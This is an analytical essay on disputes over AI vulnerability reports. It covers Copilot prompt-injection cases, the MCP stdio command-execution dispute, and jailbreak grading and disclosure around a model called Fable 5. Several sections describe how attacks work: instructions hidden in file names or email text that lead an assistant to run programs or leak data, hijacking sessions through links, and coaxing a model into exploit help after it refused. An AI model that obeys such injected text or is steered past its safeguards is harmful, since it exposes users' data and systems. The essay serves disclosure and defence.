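Courts use related tests to decide whether a product is defective, but they have their own rules about what counts. The table is only meant to help a finder and a triager see where they disagree. For instance, they may agree on the careful user but disagree about whether any change would leave the product useful.

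A common reply is that the product shows *expected behaviour*. The integrator might write that the assistant is supposed to send mail and did so. This is true, but the finder's complaint is that a stranger can decide what it sends. The finder can answer by quoting the promise on the help page next to the trial results. The integrator's reply is much stronger if the company told users plainly about the behaviour before they relied on it.

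### Users who switched off a safeguard or approved the action

Suppose the mail assistant asks for confirmation before it sends anything, but the customer has turned this off. The integrator can fairly argue that a careful customer would have left it on and prevented the leak, but the strength of that argument depends on what the customer agreed to. If the setting was labelled "Send any message to anyone without asking me", the customer accepted most of the risk. If it was labelled "Faster replies", the customer agreed to save time on their own correspondence and was not warned that the assistant could email strangers without asking. In both cases, the finder can still suggest a safer setting that skips confirmation only for known contacts.

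The finder should also confirm that the customer, rather than an attacker, changed the setting. Hidden text can make some assistants alter their own settings. When that happens, the attacker has switched off the safeguard, and the premise about default settings still holds.

Approval screens cause more disputes. A vendor may say that the user approved the action, and sometimes this settles the matter. If the screen shows that the assistant is about to send a named message to an unknown address, and the user clicks "Send", the product has done all that could reasonably be expected. But if the screen reads only "Allow the assistant to continue?", the user's approval doesn't settle the matter, because the screen didn't show what the assistant was about to do.

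The MCP project has published a standard for programs that set up a local tool with one click. According to Cantina, a security company, such a program must show the exact command it will run, clearly mark the operation as potentially dangerous, and get the user's explicit approval first. A finder can hold other approval screens to the same standard.

The finder can also capture the approval screen during a normal task and again during the attack, then compare the two. If they look alike, a careful user has no basis for accepting one and refusing the other, so the click is weak evidence of consent. If the screen during the attack shows something plainly odd, such as an unfamiliar recipient, the user shares the responsibility. How often the product asks for approval also matters, because someone who gets a hundred harmless requests a day will not study the next one.

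### Tenable and "Workspace Trust"

Microsoft and the security company Tenable disagreed over a case of this kind in 2025. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* concerns an assistant in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, that added the names of files in the open folder to the user's prompt. A file name could therefore contain an instruction. When the user typed anything, even a greeting, the assistant could follow the instruction, run a program from the folder and send the contents of another file to an outside website. An attacker could put the files in a shared code repository before the victim copied it.

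Microsoft decided in October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This editor feature asks users whether they trust a folder before letting its contents run freely. Tenable's advisory therefore states that there will be no fix.

Tenable could prove that the user had done something ordinary and that someone else could have supplied the files. GitHub, which is part of Microsoft, could also have changed the product, for instance by keeping file names out of the prompt. It is much less clear that the attack crossed a security boundary. A user who trusts a folder has already accepted that programs in it may run, so an attacker who can plant files there gains less from the assistant than the demonstration suggests. Tenable acknowledged that some of the actions needed the user's approval, but argued that people approve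 actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a set-up program is a plausible step in many projects. Both points are reasonable, but a careful user could have read the program before approving it.

Microsoft had the better case on the demonstration that Tenable submitted, but Tenable's case is stronger on two narrower points. Trusting the files in a folder is not the same as letting their names act as instructions, and a user makes the trust decision only once for each folder. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) describes how, with another feature that relies on Workspace Trust, harmful additions to a repository can run without further confirmation once a developer has trusted it.

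The outcome might have been different if Tenable had shown the attack working in a folder the user had not trusted, or without any approval, because Microsoft could not then have relied on either safeguard. Tenable tried versions that sent data by a web request without the set-up program, and found a trade-off between the number of files the attacker must plant and the number of actions the victim must approve. It also reported that the attack sometimes failed, but gave no success rate. A table of the approvals and success rate for each version would have made it harder for Microsoft to answer in general terms.

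### Russell's attacks on his own session

A finder who attacks only their own session has a harder case to make. In January 2026 John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, publicly criticised Microsoft for declining four reports about Copilot. According to TecnetOne, a technology company, the reports covered direct and indirect prompt injection that revealed Copilot's system prompt (the hidden instructions for how it should behave), a way to get round the upload limits by encoding a forbidden type of file as plain text and rebuilding it during the session, and the running of commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

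Microsoft judged the reports by its published criteria and found that the behaviours crossed no defined security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained access to data or permissions they should not have had. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft told Russell that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

Microsoft was right about most of these findings by the standard of the six premises. The only person affected was the one who uploaded the file or ran the command. Running commands in an isolated environment is harmless to others unless something gets out. The upload limit is a less clear case because Russell did get past a rule. To establish that this was a vulnerability, he would have needed to show what the rule protected, for example by demonstrating that the rebuilt file could affect another customer or Microsoft's servers.

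TecnetOne also cites OWASP's position that revealing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. OWASP sees the danger in what the prompt contains or does, such as holding secret data or enforcing a security rule that the reader can now avoid. This is close to Google's older rule on extracted instructions. Finders can check the text for such problems before reporting it.

The indirect prompt injection was Russell's most promising finding, because in an indirect attack someone other than the user writes the harmful text. One expert in the debate described a Word document with a hidden prompt that made Copilot behave erratically and crash. The victim in that case is an innocent reader. A crash or a revealed system prompt is still a small harm, so a report on this finding would have needed to show an outsider's text gaining access to the reader's private data.

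Another Copilot case from the same month shows how much difference that would have made. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis hijacked Copilot Personal sessions with a single link. After the victim clicked it, the attacker could keep control of the session and extract information such as the victim's location, recently opened files and conversation history. Microsoft patched this flaw. Like Russell's findings, it depended on Copilot following instructions it should have ignored, but here an outsider could obtain another person's data.

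Reprompt also helps to answer the objection that an attack needs *social engineering*, meaning that the attacker has to trick somebody. Reprompt required the user to click a link, and Microsoft fixed it anyway. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records that in August 2026 Microsoft patched another Varonis finding, in which a crafted link made Copilot run a prompt without the user's consent. People open links and emails all day, and they can't tell from clicking what prompt is behind a link. The objection is fairer when the attack depends mostly on deception. The finder can test this by imagining the same trick without the AI. A caller who talks a customer into forwarding a letter needs no assistant, so the assistant isn't to blame. The attack on the mail assistant involves no trick, because the customer doesn't do anything.

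Some of Microsoft's defenders also argued that prompt injection is a known limit of language models. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. This changed-product comparison suggests that a company can do something about the behaviour. It doesn't show that the behaviour harms anyone, which was Microsoft's main objection. It also doesn't show whether the model or the software around it made the difference. HackingPassion points out that Microsoft had just begun to enable Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers. Repeating the tests in Copilot with one of those models would have helped to separate the two explanations.

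For the mail assistant, the finder can accept that no company has made a model that always ignores a stranger's instructions. That limit explains why the assistant obeys, but not why the integrator let an assistant with this weakness send private mail without asking. The better known the limit is, the harder it is for a company to say it could not have foreseen the result.

### The Model Context Protocol dispute

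Even when the user is clearly not at fault, two companies may each hold the other responsible. The MCP dispute began with a finding about how applications start local tools. MCP can connect an application to a tool on the same computer through *stdio* (standard input and output). The application starts the tool as a separate program and exchanges text with it. It usually reads the command for starting the tool from a configuration file, and the official software kits (SDKs) pass that command to the operating system. The SDK then tries to communicate with the new program. If the program is not an MCP tool, the user gets an error message, but the program has already run.

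Researchers at OX Security, a company that sells security tools, noticed this in an application called GPT Researcher. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they first suspected a connector made by LangChain, then traced the behaviour to MCP's official code. They published their results in April 2026. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the behaviour a "systemic vulnerability" because every developer who builds on the kits inherits it. The researchers had used the same method to run commands on six live services. They had also submitted a harmless test to 11 online directories of MCP tools, and nine accepted it.

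OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found about 7,000 servers on public addresses and extrapolated from that number, so the estimate is rough.

The finding led to CVE numbers for products built on MCP. A later list, OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, contains 12 of them.

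| How an attacker's input reaches the command | Products |
|---|---|
| Through a settings page or an exposed service | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
| Through the options of a command that the product's filter allows | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
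| Through a web page that an AI coding tool reads | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| Through a network request that selects a hidden option | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |

OX first listed Bisheng and Jaaz under the same number. By 1 May, VentureBeat had reported fixes for LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT and Flowise, while the status of Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat was unconfirmed. Upsonic added a warning.

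None of the 12 numbers was assigned to the protocol or its software kits. OX attributes the products' flaws to one cause in Anthropic's code. A defender of Anthropic can read the same list as 12 products that each let the wrong person fill in a command.

### What Anthropic said, and who reported it

Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, but it still maintains the official kits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Most of what the press later printed as Anthropic's position came through OX, from their private correspondence.

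According to VentureBeat, "expected" is the only word Anthropic explicitly put on record, and Tom's Hardware describes even that as something Anthropic told the researchers. The claim that Anthropic considers the design a "secure default" comes from OX, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes a fuller version of the sentence. OX is also the source for the claims that Anthropic left input checking to developers, rejected changes to the protocol and did not object to publication. Anthropic had issued no separate public statement by 1 May and did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

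ITPro quotes Anthropic as telling OX that the finding was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before it edits a configuration file, but not for a web application in which a stranger can type a command into a settings page, because the victim never sees a permission request. Without the full correspondence, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Anthropic meant the statement to cover both situations.

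The MCP project's own documents are better evidence. Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic changed the project's security file to advise caution with stdio connections. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the reasoning in more detail. A local tool can already run code because somebody has started it, so the kit does not try to protect the application and the tool from each other. The policy warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and makes developers responsible for any isolation they want. This covers a malicious tool that the user has chosen to run, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a stranger chooses the tool, which was the problem in most of OX's cases. The policy does count injection flaws in the official kits as vulnerabilities, so OX and Anthropic could read it differently.

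### Whether a launch command is like installing a package

VentureBeat sets out the strongest argument for Anthropic. Stdio exists to start programs on the user's own computer, and anyone who can write to the configuration file already has permission to run programs there, so the command gives them no new permissions. Restricting the kit to certain commands would either break useful tools or let an attacker put harmful code inside an allowed tool.

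Hirschberg, chief technology officer of another security company, ARMO, compares MCP with older developer tools. The package manager npm runs commands that a package's author has put in a text file, and a worm called Shai-Hulud used this feature in 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages. Jupyter, a data analysis tool, has started programs from a similar configuration file since about 2015. Hirschberg says that nobody calls these designs critical vulnerabilities, and that MCP's protection is about average. Applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop ask the user to approve each tool and need a restart. Protection is weaker for one configuration file for development environments, which can run a command when the user merely opens a folder.

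The comparison with installing a package works well for a developer who deliberately installs an MCP tool. It works less well for LangFlow, a web application in which OX could gain access without logging in and then supply a command, because nobody chooses to let strangers install packages on their server. Hirschberg makes a similar distinction with the version-control program Git, which runs scripts from a certain folder by design. In 2024 a crafted repository could write its own script into that folder, and this did receive a CVE number. The flaw was that an outsider could add a script, rather than that Git ran scripts from the folder. By that standard, OX had found real vulnerabilities in the applications, as Hirschberg accepts.

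He also concedes that AI agents weaken his comparison. Developers of the older tools assumed that a person would look at a configuration file before anything ran. Text on a web page can lead an agent to write such a file. In Windsurf, this happened once the agent had read the page, without any action by the user. OX explains that other coding tools received no CVE numbers for the same pattern because they asked the user at least once, even if the user could not tell what the change would do.

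### OX's proposed fixes

OX proposed four changes. Under *manifest-only execution*, an application could start only tools from a fixed list, so users would pick a tool by name instead of supplying a command. An *allowlist* in the kits would block risky programs by default. Developers who want to accept variable commands would have to set an *opt-in flag* in their code. Directories of MCP tools would have to verify developers and require a signed description of what each tool does.

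The allowlist looks weakest because OX's researchers got past the ones in Flowise and Upsonic. Both allowed only certain commands, but the researchers placed their command in the options of a permitted program. A similar filter inside Anthropic's kit could fail in the same way, though flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing tool, takes the bypasses as proof that Anthropic can't leave checks to developers.

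Manifest-only execution would have stopped a stranger from typing a command into a settings page, provided the stranger could not edit the manifest. It would not by itself have protected a tool like Windsurf if the agent could add an entry. Application developers can also build the same arrangement without Anthropic, and Cantina recommends that they do so by letting users choose an approved tool without giving them access to the command.

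The opt-in flag has the best balance of benefit and disruption. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, explained in bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the kit could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a flag whose name states the danger. Existing applications would need a small change, but none would lose a function. A careless developer could still switch the flag on, but anyone reviewing the code would see that decision, and automated tools could search for it.

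### Dividing responsibility between companies

The two comparisons also work between companies if a careful integrator replaces the careful user. A careful integrator would not have let strangers supply a command, and several integrators fixed their products without any change to MCP, so much of the responsibility lies with the integrators. For LangFlow, some of it also lies with the operators who put more than 900 copies on the public internet.

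Changing the development kit would have helped too. Besides the 12 vulnerability numbers from its own research, OX lists five that followed from other people's reports of the same kind of flaw, including one in MCP Inspector, the protocol project's own testing tool. Carter Rees, a technology executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, argues that a fault is no longer a developer's mistake when it recurs in so many independent products. The total shows that the mistake was easy to foresee, although it doesn't give a failure rate, because there is no count of the integrators who handled the command safely. The maintainers plainly understood the danger, since their notes of 31 March 2026, as quoted by Cantina, describe stdio as "arbitrary local binary execution".

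Anthropic therefore had the better case against filtering commands in the kit, and OX had the better case for a safer default. "Expected behaviour" is a fair reply to a developer who asked for a program and got one, but it is a poor reason to leave out an easily added safeguard after the developers of a dozen products have misused the feature.

A large revision of the protocol took effect on 28 July 2026, but it did not make the change OX wanted. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the revision strengthens the rules for signing in and removes some older risks, such as prompts that a server could start by itself. None of the changes the article describes limits which commands stdio will run. The security company Akamai thinks the revision puts more responsibility on developers and operators, and Kale (2026), in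 *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reaches the same conclusion from building such systems. The Model Context Protocol project also has a security group whose tasks include isolating local tools and helping finders reach the right maintainers.

A user may have no one to turn to if the provider of an AI model and the maker of a tool it uses both disclaim the same risk. HashiCorp, for example, offers an MCP tool for Vault, its product for storing passwords and keys. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses of the underlying AI model from the threats it covers, which is reasonable because HashiCorp doesn't control the model. But if the model's provider answers that integrators must limit what the model can do, the two companies could keep referring a report about a model misusing the tool to each other indefinitely.

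The finder can avoid this by asking each company only for a change that it can make itself. In the report on the mail assistant to the integrator, the finder should ask it to require the user's consent before private text leaves the mailbox, which would stop the leak even if the model kept obeying strangers. In the report to the model's provider, the finder should include the trials in which the assistant obeyed and ask whether the model has a reliable way to mark an email as untrusted. If it does and the integrator didn't use it, the integrator bears more of the responsibility. If the provider sold the integrator a ready-made mail connector that sends without asking by default, the provider shares the responsibility, because an integrator who followed the provider's instructions would have shipped the same flaw.

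## Jailbreaks: when the user is the one misusing the product

A customer could also use the mail assistant against other people, for instance by bypassing its safeguards and having it write malware to attach to a message. The customer is responsible for this misuse because nobody else supplied the harmful input.

The provider can still be responsible for the safeguard. A burglar who picks a lock is guilty of the burglary, but a company that sold the lock as pick-proof also has to explain why it opened. How much the provider must answer for depends on what it said the safeguard would do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, in June 2026, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so a single successful jailbreak didn't contradict its claims. A jailbreak that was easy to find and unlocked many kinds of attack would have contradicted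 them, because Anthropic had aimed to make broad jailbreaks very hard to find.

### What a jailbreak report has to show

The finder first needs to identify which published safeguard failed. Fable 5 has *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. After the dispute described below, Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers should and should not block.

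| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems (even for authorised tests), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
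| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

With such a list, a finder can report that the model produced working ransomware, which belongs in the first category, and the vendor can't reply that the behaviour was acceptable. An answer in the third category is a much weaker finding, because Anthropic blocks many of those requests only as a precaution. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt isn't on the list, since Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

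The report must then show how broadly and how reliably the jailbreak works. Suppose a finder chooses 12 forbidden requests in advance, covering several kinds of task, and tries each in five fresh conversations. Jailbreak A works every time on one request and never on the other 11, so it succeeds in 5 of 60 trials (8 per cent). Jailbreak B works once on each of ten requests, so it succeeds in 10 of 60 (17 per cent). B is broader than A but less reliable, though a patient attacker may still prefer it. Because a single success rate can hide this difference, the report should give the result for each request. It should also include results for the same requests without the jailbreak as a control.

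Finally, the finder should show what the output adds to the tools people already have. One way is to put the same requests to other widely available models and ask someone who knows the subject to compare the answers. The finder shouldn't do this for biological or chemical weapons, because the comparison would produce more hazardous text. The vendor's specialists can do it instead.

### The Fable 5 episode

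The Fable 5 dispute was largely about that last question. In April 2026 Anthropic had given a small group of companies a model called Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Trusted Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had Anthropic's strongest safeguards so far.

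Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had researchers testing Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they found a way past its safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

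Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick putting both models under export controls, which barred access by any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

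That night Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that a rule requiring recalls for such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The company also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although by then Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

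CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) records that the administration considered the source of the finding a "highly credible trusted partner". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. An official added that no rival model had reached Mythos's level. The official's point is the best argument for the government's position, because a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing military use of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

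Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 at first refused to look for security flaws, but the researchers got it to help through other requests and turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps. Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass. Anthropic describes one of the results as code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. The two descriptions are compatible, because a script that checks whether a patch works often has to attempt the attack.

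Dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

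Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached into the safety margin but exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

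This is good evidence that attackers gained little from the outputs in the report. It doesn't show that the safeguard worked, since Fable 5 refused one request and then gave similar help in response to others. The evidence is also incomplete, because neither Amazon's report nor the details of what the other companies told officials are public.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

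The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these, but even a low one would affect many people. To use invented numbers, if 100 out of a million coding requests used the technique and the classifier wrongly stopped 1 per cent of the others, it would catch about 99 attacks and block almost 10,000 innocent requests, or roughly 100 for every attack. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and in July was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails".

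On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email. His statement did not settle whether the original order had been justified.

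Amazon had followed coordinated disclosure by telling the vendor first. But at most two days passed between the model's release and Jassy's call, and the two companies had no agreed way to decide how serious the finding was. The officials who heard about it had no such method either.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

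| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | One simple prompt is enough to get a usable attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
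| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick out the one good answer among many bad ones.

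The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which later judgement can raise but never lower. The draft gives three reasons for raising it: a particular output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer has no quick way to reduce the risk, or the jailbreak becomes more serious when combined with other unfixed findings. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and an attack example of the kind found in common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

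Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs used. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been very high, because the attacker would have gained a way into systems all over the world. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that makes a model find it gains the attacker nothing and scores zero, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

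The example also shows why the draft needs to let assessors raise the level at their discretion. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, and if it had taken months to develop, it would also score 0 for discoverability. The sum could then understate a critical danger. An assessor in 2021 could have corrected this by raising the level based on the output alone.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding shows no capability gain and is rated CJS-0. The rule sensibly prevents an emergency response to information that anyone can get. But the comparison changes whenever somebody releases a more capable model. If two companies' models can both be jailbroken into the same dangerous task, each company could cite the other's model as an existing tool and rate its own failure CJS-0. The scale would be more dependable if assessors compared the jailbroken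 model only with what other models do while their safeguards are working.

On the discoverability axis, a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score 0, while the same technique gets the full score once it is on social media. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger. But if a vendor also uses the total score to decide which reports to deal with first, researchers who keep quiet will wait longer than those who publish.

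Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a different objection, that the draft ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter points out that CVSS base scores have the same limitation, yet many organisations used them as their main guide to urgency. It favours combining the draft with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader OWASP scheme that the newsletter's author helped to found.

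CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic announced its draft. Universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no separate axis on Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak lasts for only a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent performs by itself. Measuring depth addresses part of the newsletter's objection, because a jailbreak that lasts through a long task can do more damage in an agent.

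### Who should grade a jailbreak

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and announced the result. Nobody has shown that the result was wrong, and Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter reached similar conclusions. But a company that grades its own failures has an obvious reason to be lenient, especially when it has filed to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in June.

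*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how this looks to finders. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He says that the companies listen to his organisation but dispute the severity of its findings, set the dates for updates on their own and don't guarantee that they will act. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, has reported jailbreaks as an individual. Both say that a finding that one company puts in its top category might hardly interest another, because each uses its own criteria and often keeps them private.

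CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess it and decide when to disclose it. Government testers have access to classified information about threats, and they don't sell the model. But the Fable 5 episode gives reason to doubt that the government would be a neutral judge, since the administration was in a bitter dispute with the company it was judging. CNAS's proposal would at least have required officials to reproduce the jailbreak and try it on other models before they chose a response.

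For the near future, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a more practical system in which the developer would normally grade reports itself, using criteria published in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply. A finder who disagreed could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would include the decision in published totals. This keeps grading fast and leaves it with the developer, which alone can see its logs and classifiers. It also lets outsiders notice a company that overrules experts unusually often. In 2024, Cattell's group had proposed an independent panel for disputed flaws, but not a public count of the times a vendor ignored it.

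### Where finders can report jailbreaks

Where a finder can report a jailbreak depends on its subject as much as on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biological jailbreaks through closed programmes, and Anthropic has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | The agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
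| Anthropic, biology | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Finders need consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber (Fable 5) | Anyone | None | No agreement; finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |

A *universal* jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, a single prompt had to get answers to all five of the company's test questions from a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first success. It later doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July.

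Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants test a copy of its newest model and classifiers for free. Anthropic grades the answers by an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not the test questions or how the safeguards work.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form through which anyone could submit a universal jailbreak related to biological threats. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem, at least for early 2026, when they write that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. But the form's description promised neither a reply nor a publication date, so the form met only part of what they ask for.

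They praise the cyber programme because it also lets finders report the same jailbreak to other companies. They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two approaches to outside pressure, since the company opened the cyber programme after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. The subject matter may also explain some of the difference, because defenders can patch software once they know about a vulnerability, but nobody can protect people from a new disease in the same way.

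Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). It relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products, which record technical details that an email would lack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain how they had obtained it, and they received no acknowledgement.

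Google's reason may justify refusing to pay for each jailbreak, but it is a less convincing reason for having no dedicated place to report one, because a team working on a long-term fix also needs to know which methods work. Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address for model problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Such silence could be due to under-staffing or to a fear that a record of the report might later help someone sue.

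### What should stay secret, and for how long

Keeping a jailbreak secret is easier to justify than keeping most software vulnerabilities secret. An attacker who reads about a software vulnerability often has to write a program to exploit it, but can paste a published jailbreak straight into a chatbot. The same prompt may work on models from several companies, including companies that haven't been warned. If a fix is too narrow, the published prompt is a good starting point for finding a variant. A later fix also doesn't help if someone has already used the prompt to get instructions for a weapon.

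These arguments support keeping the prompts and the harmful answers secret, in some cases permanently, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to fix it. Readers can't use those facts to attack anyone, and customers and governments need them to judge a company's safeguards. The agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic cover both kinds of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, which could leave that company's users needlessly exposed.

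Strict agreements can also drive finders away. Some researchers publish on social media because they don't want to give up the right to discuss their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one potential participant who considered an agreement in this field "a lot to ask". Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, some finders may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

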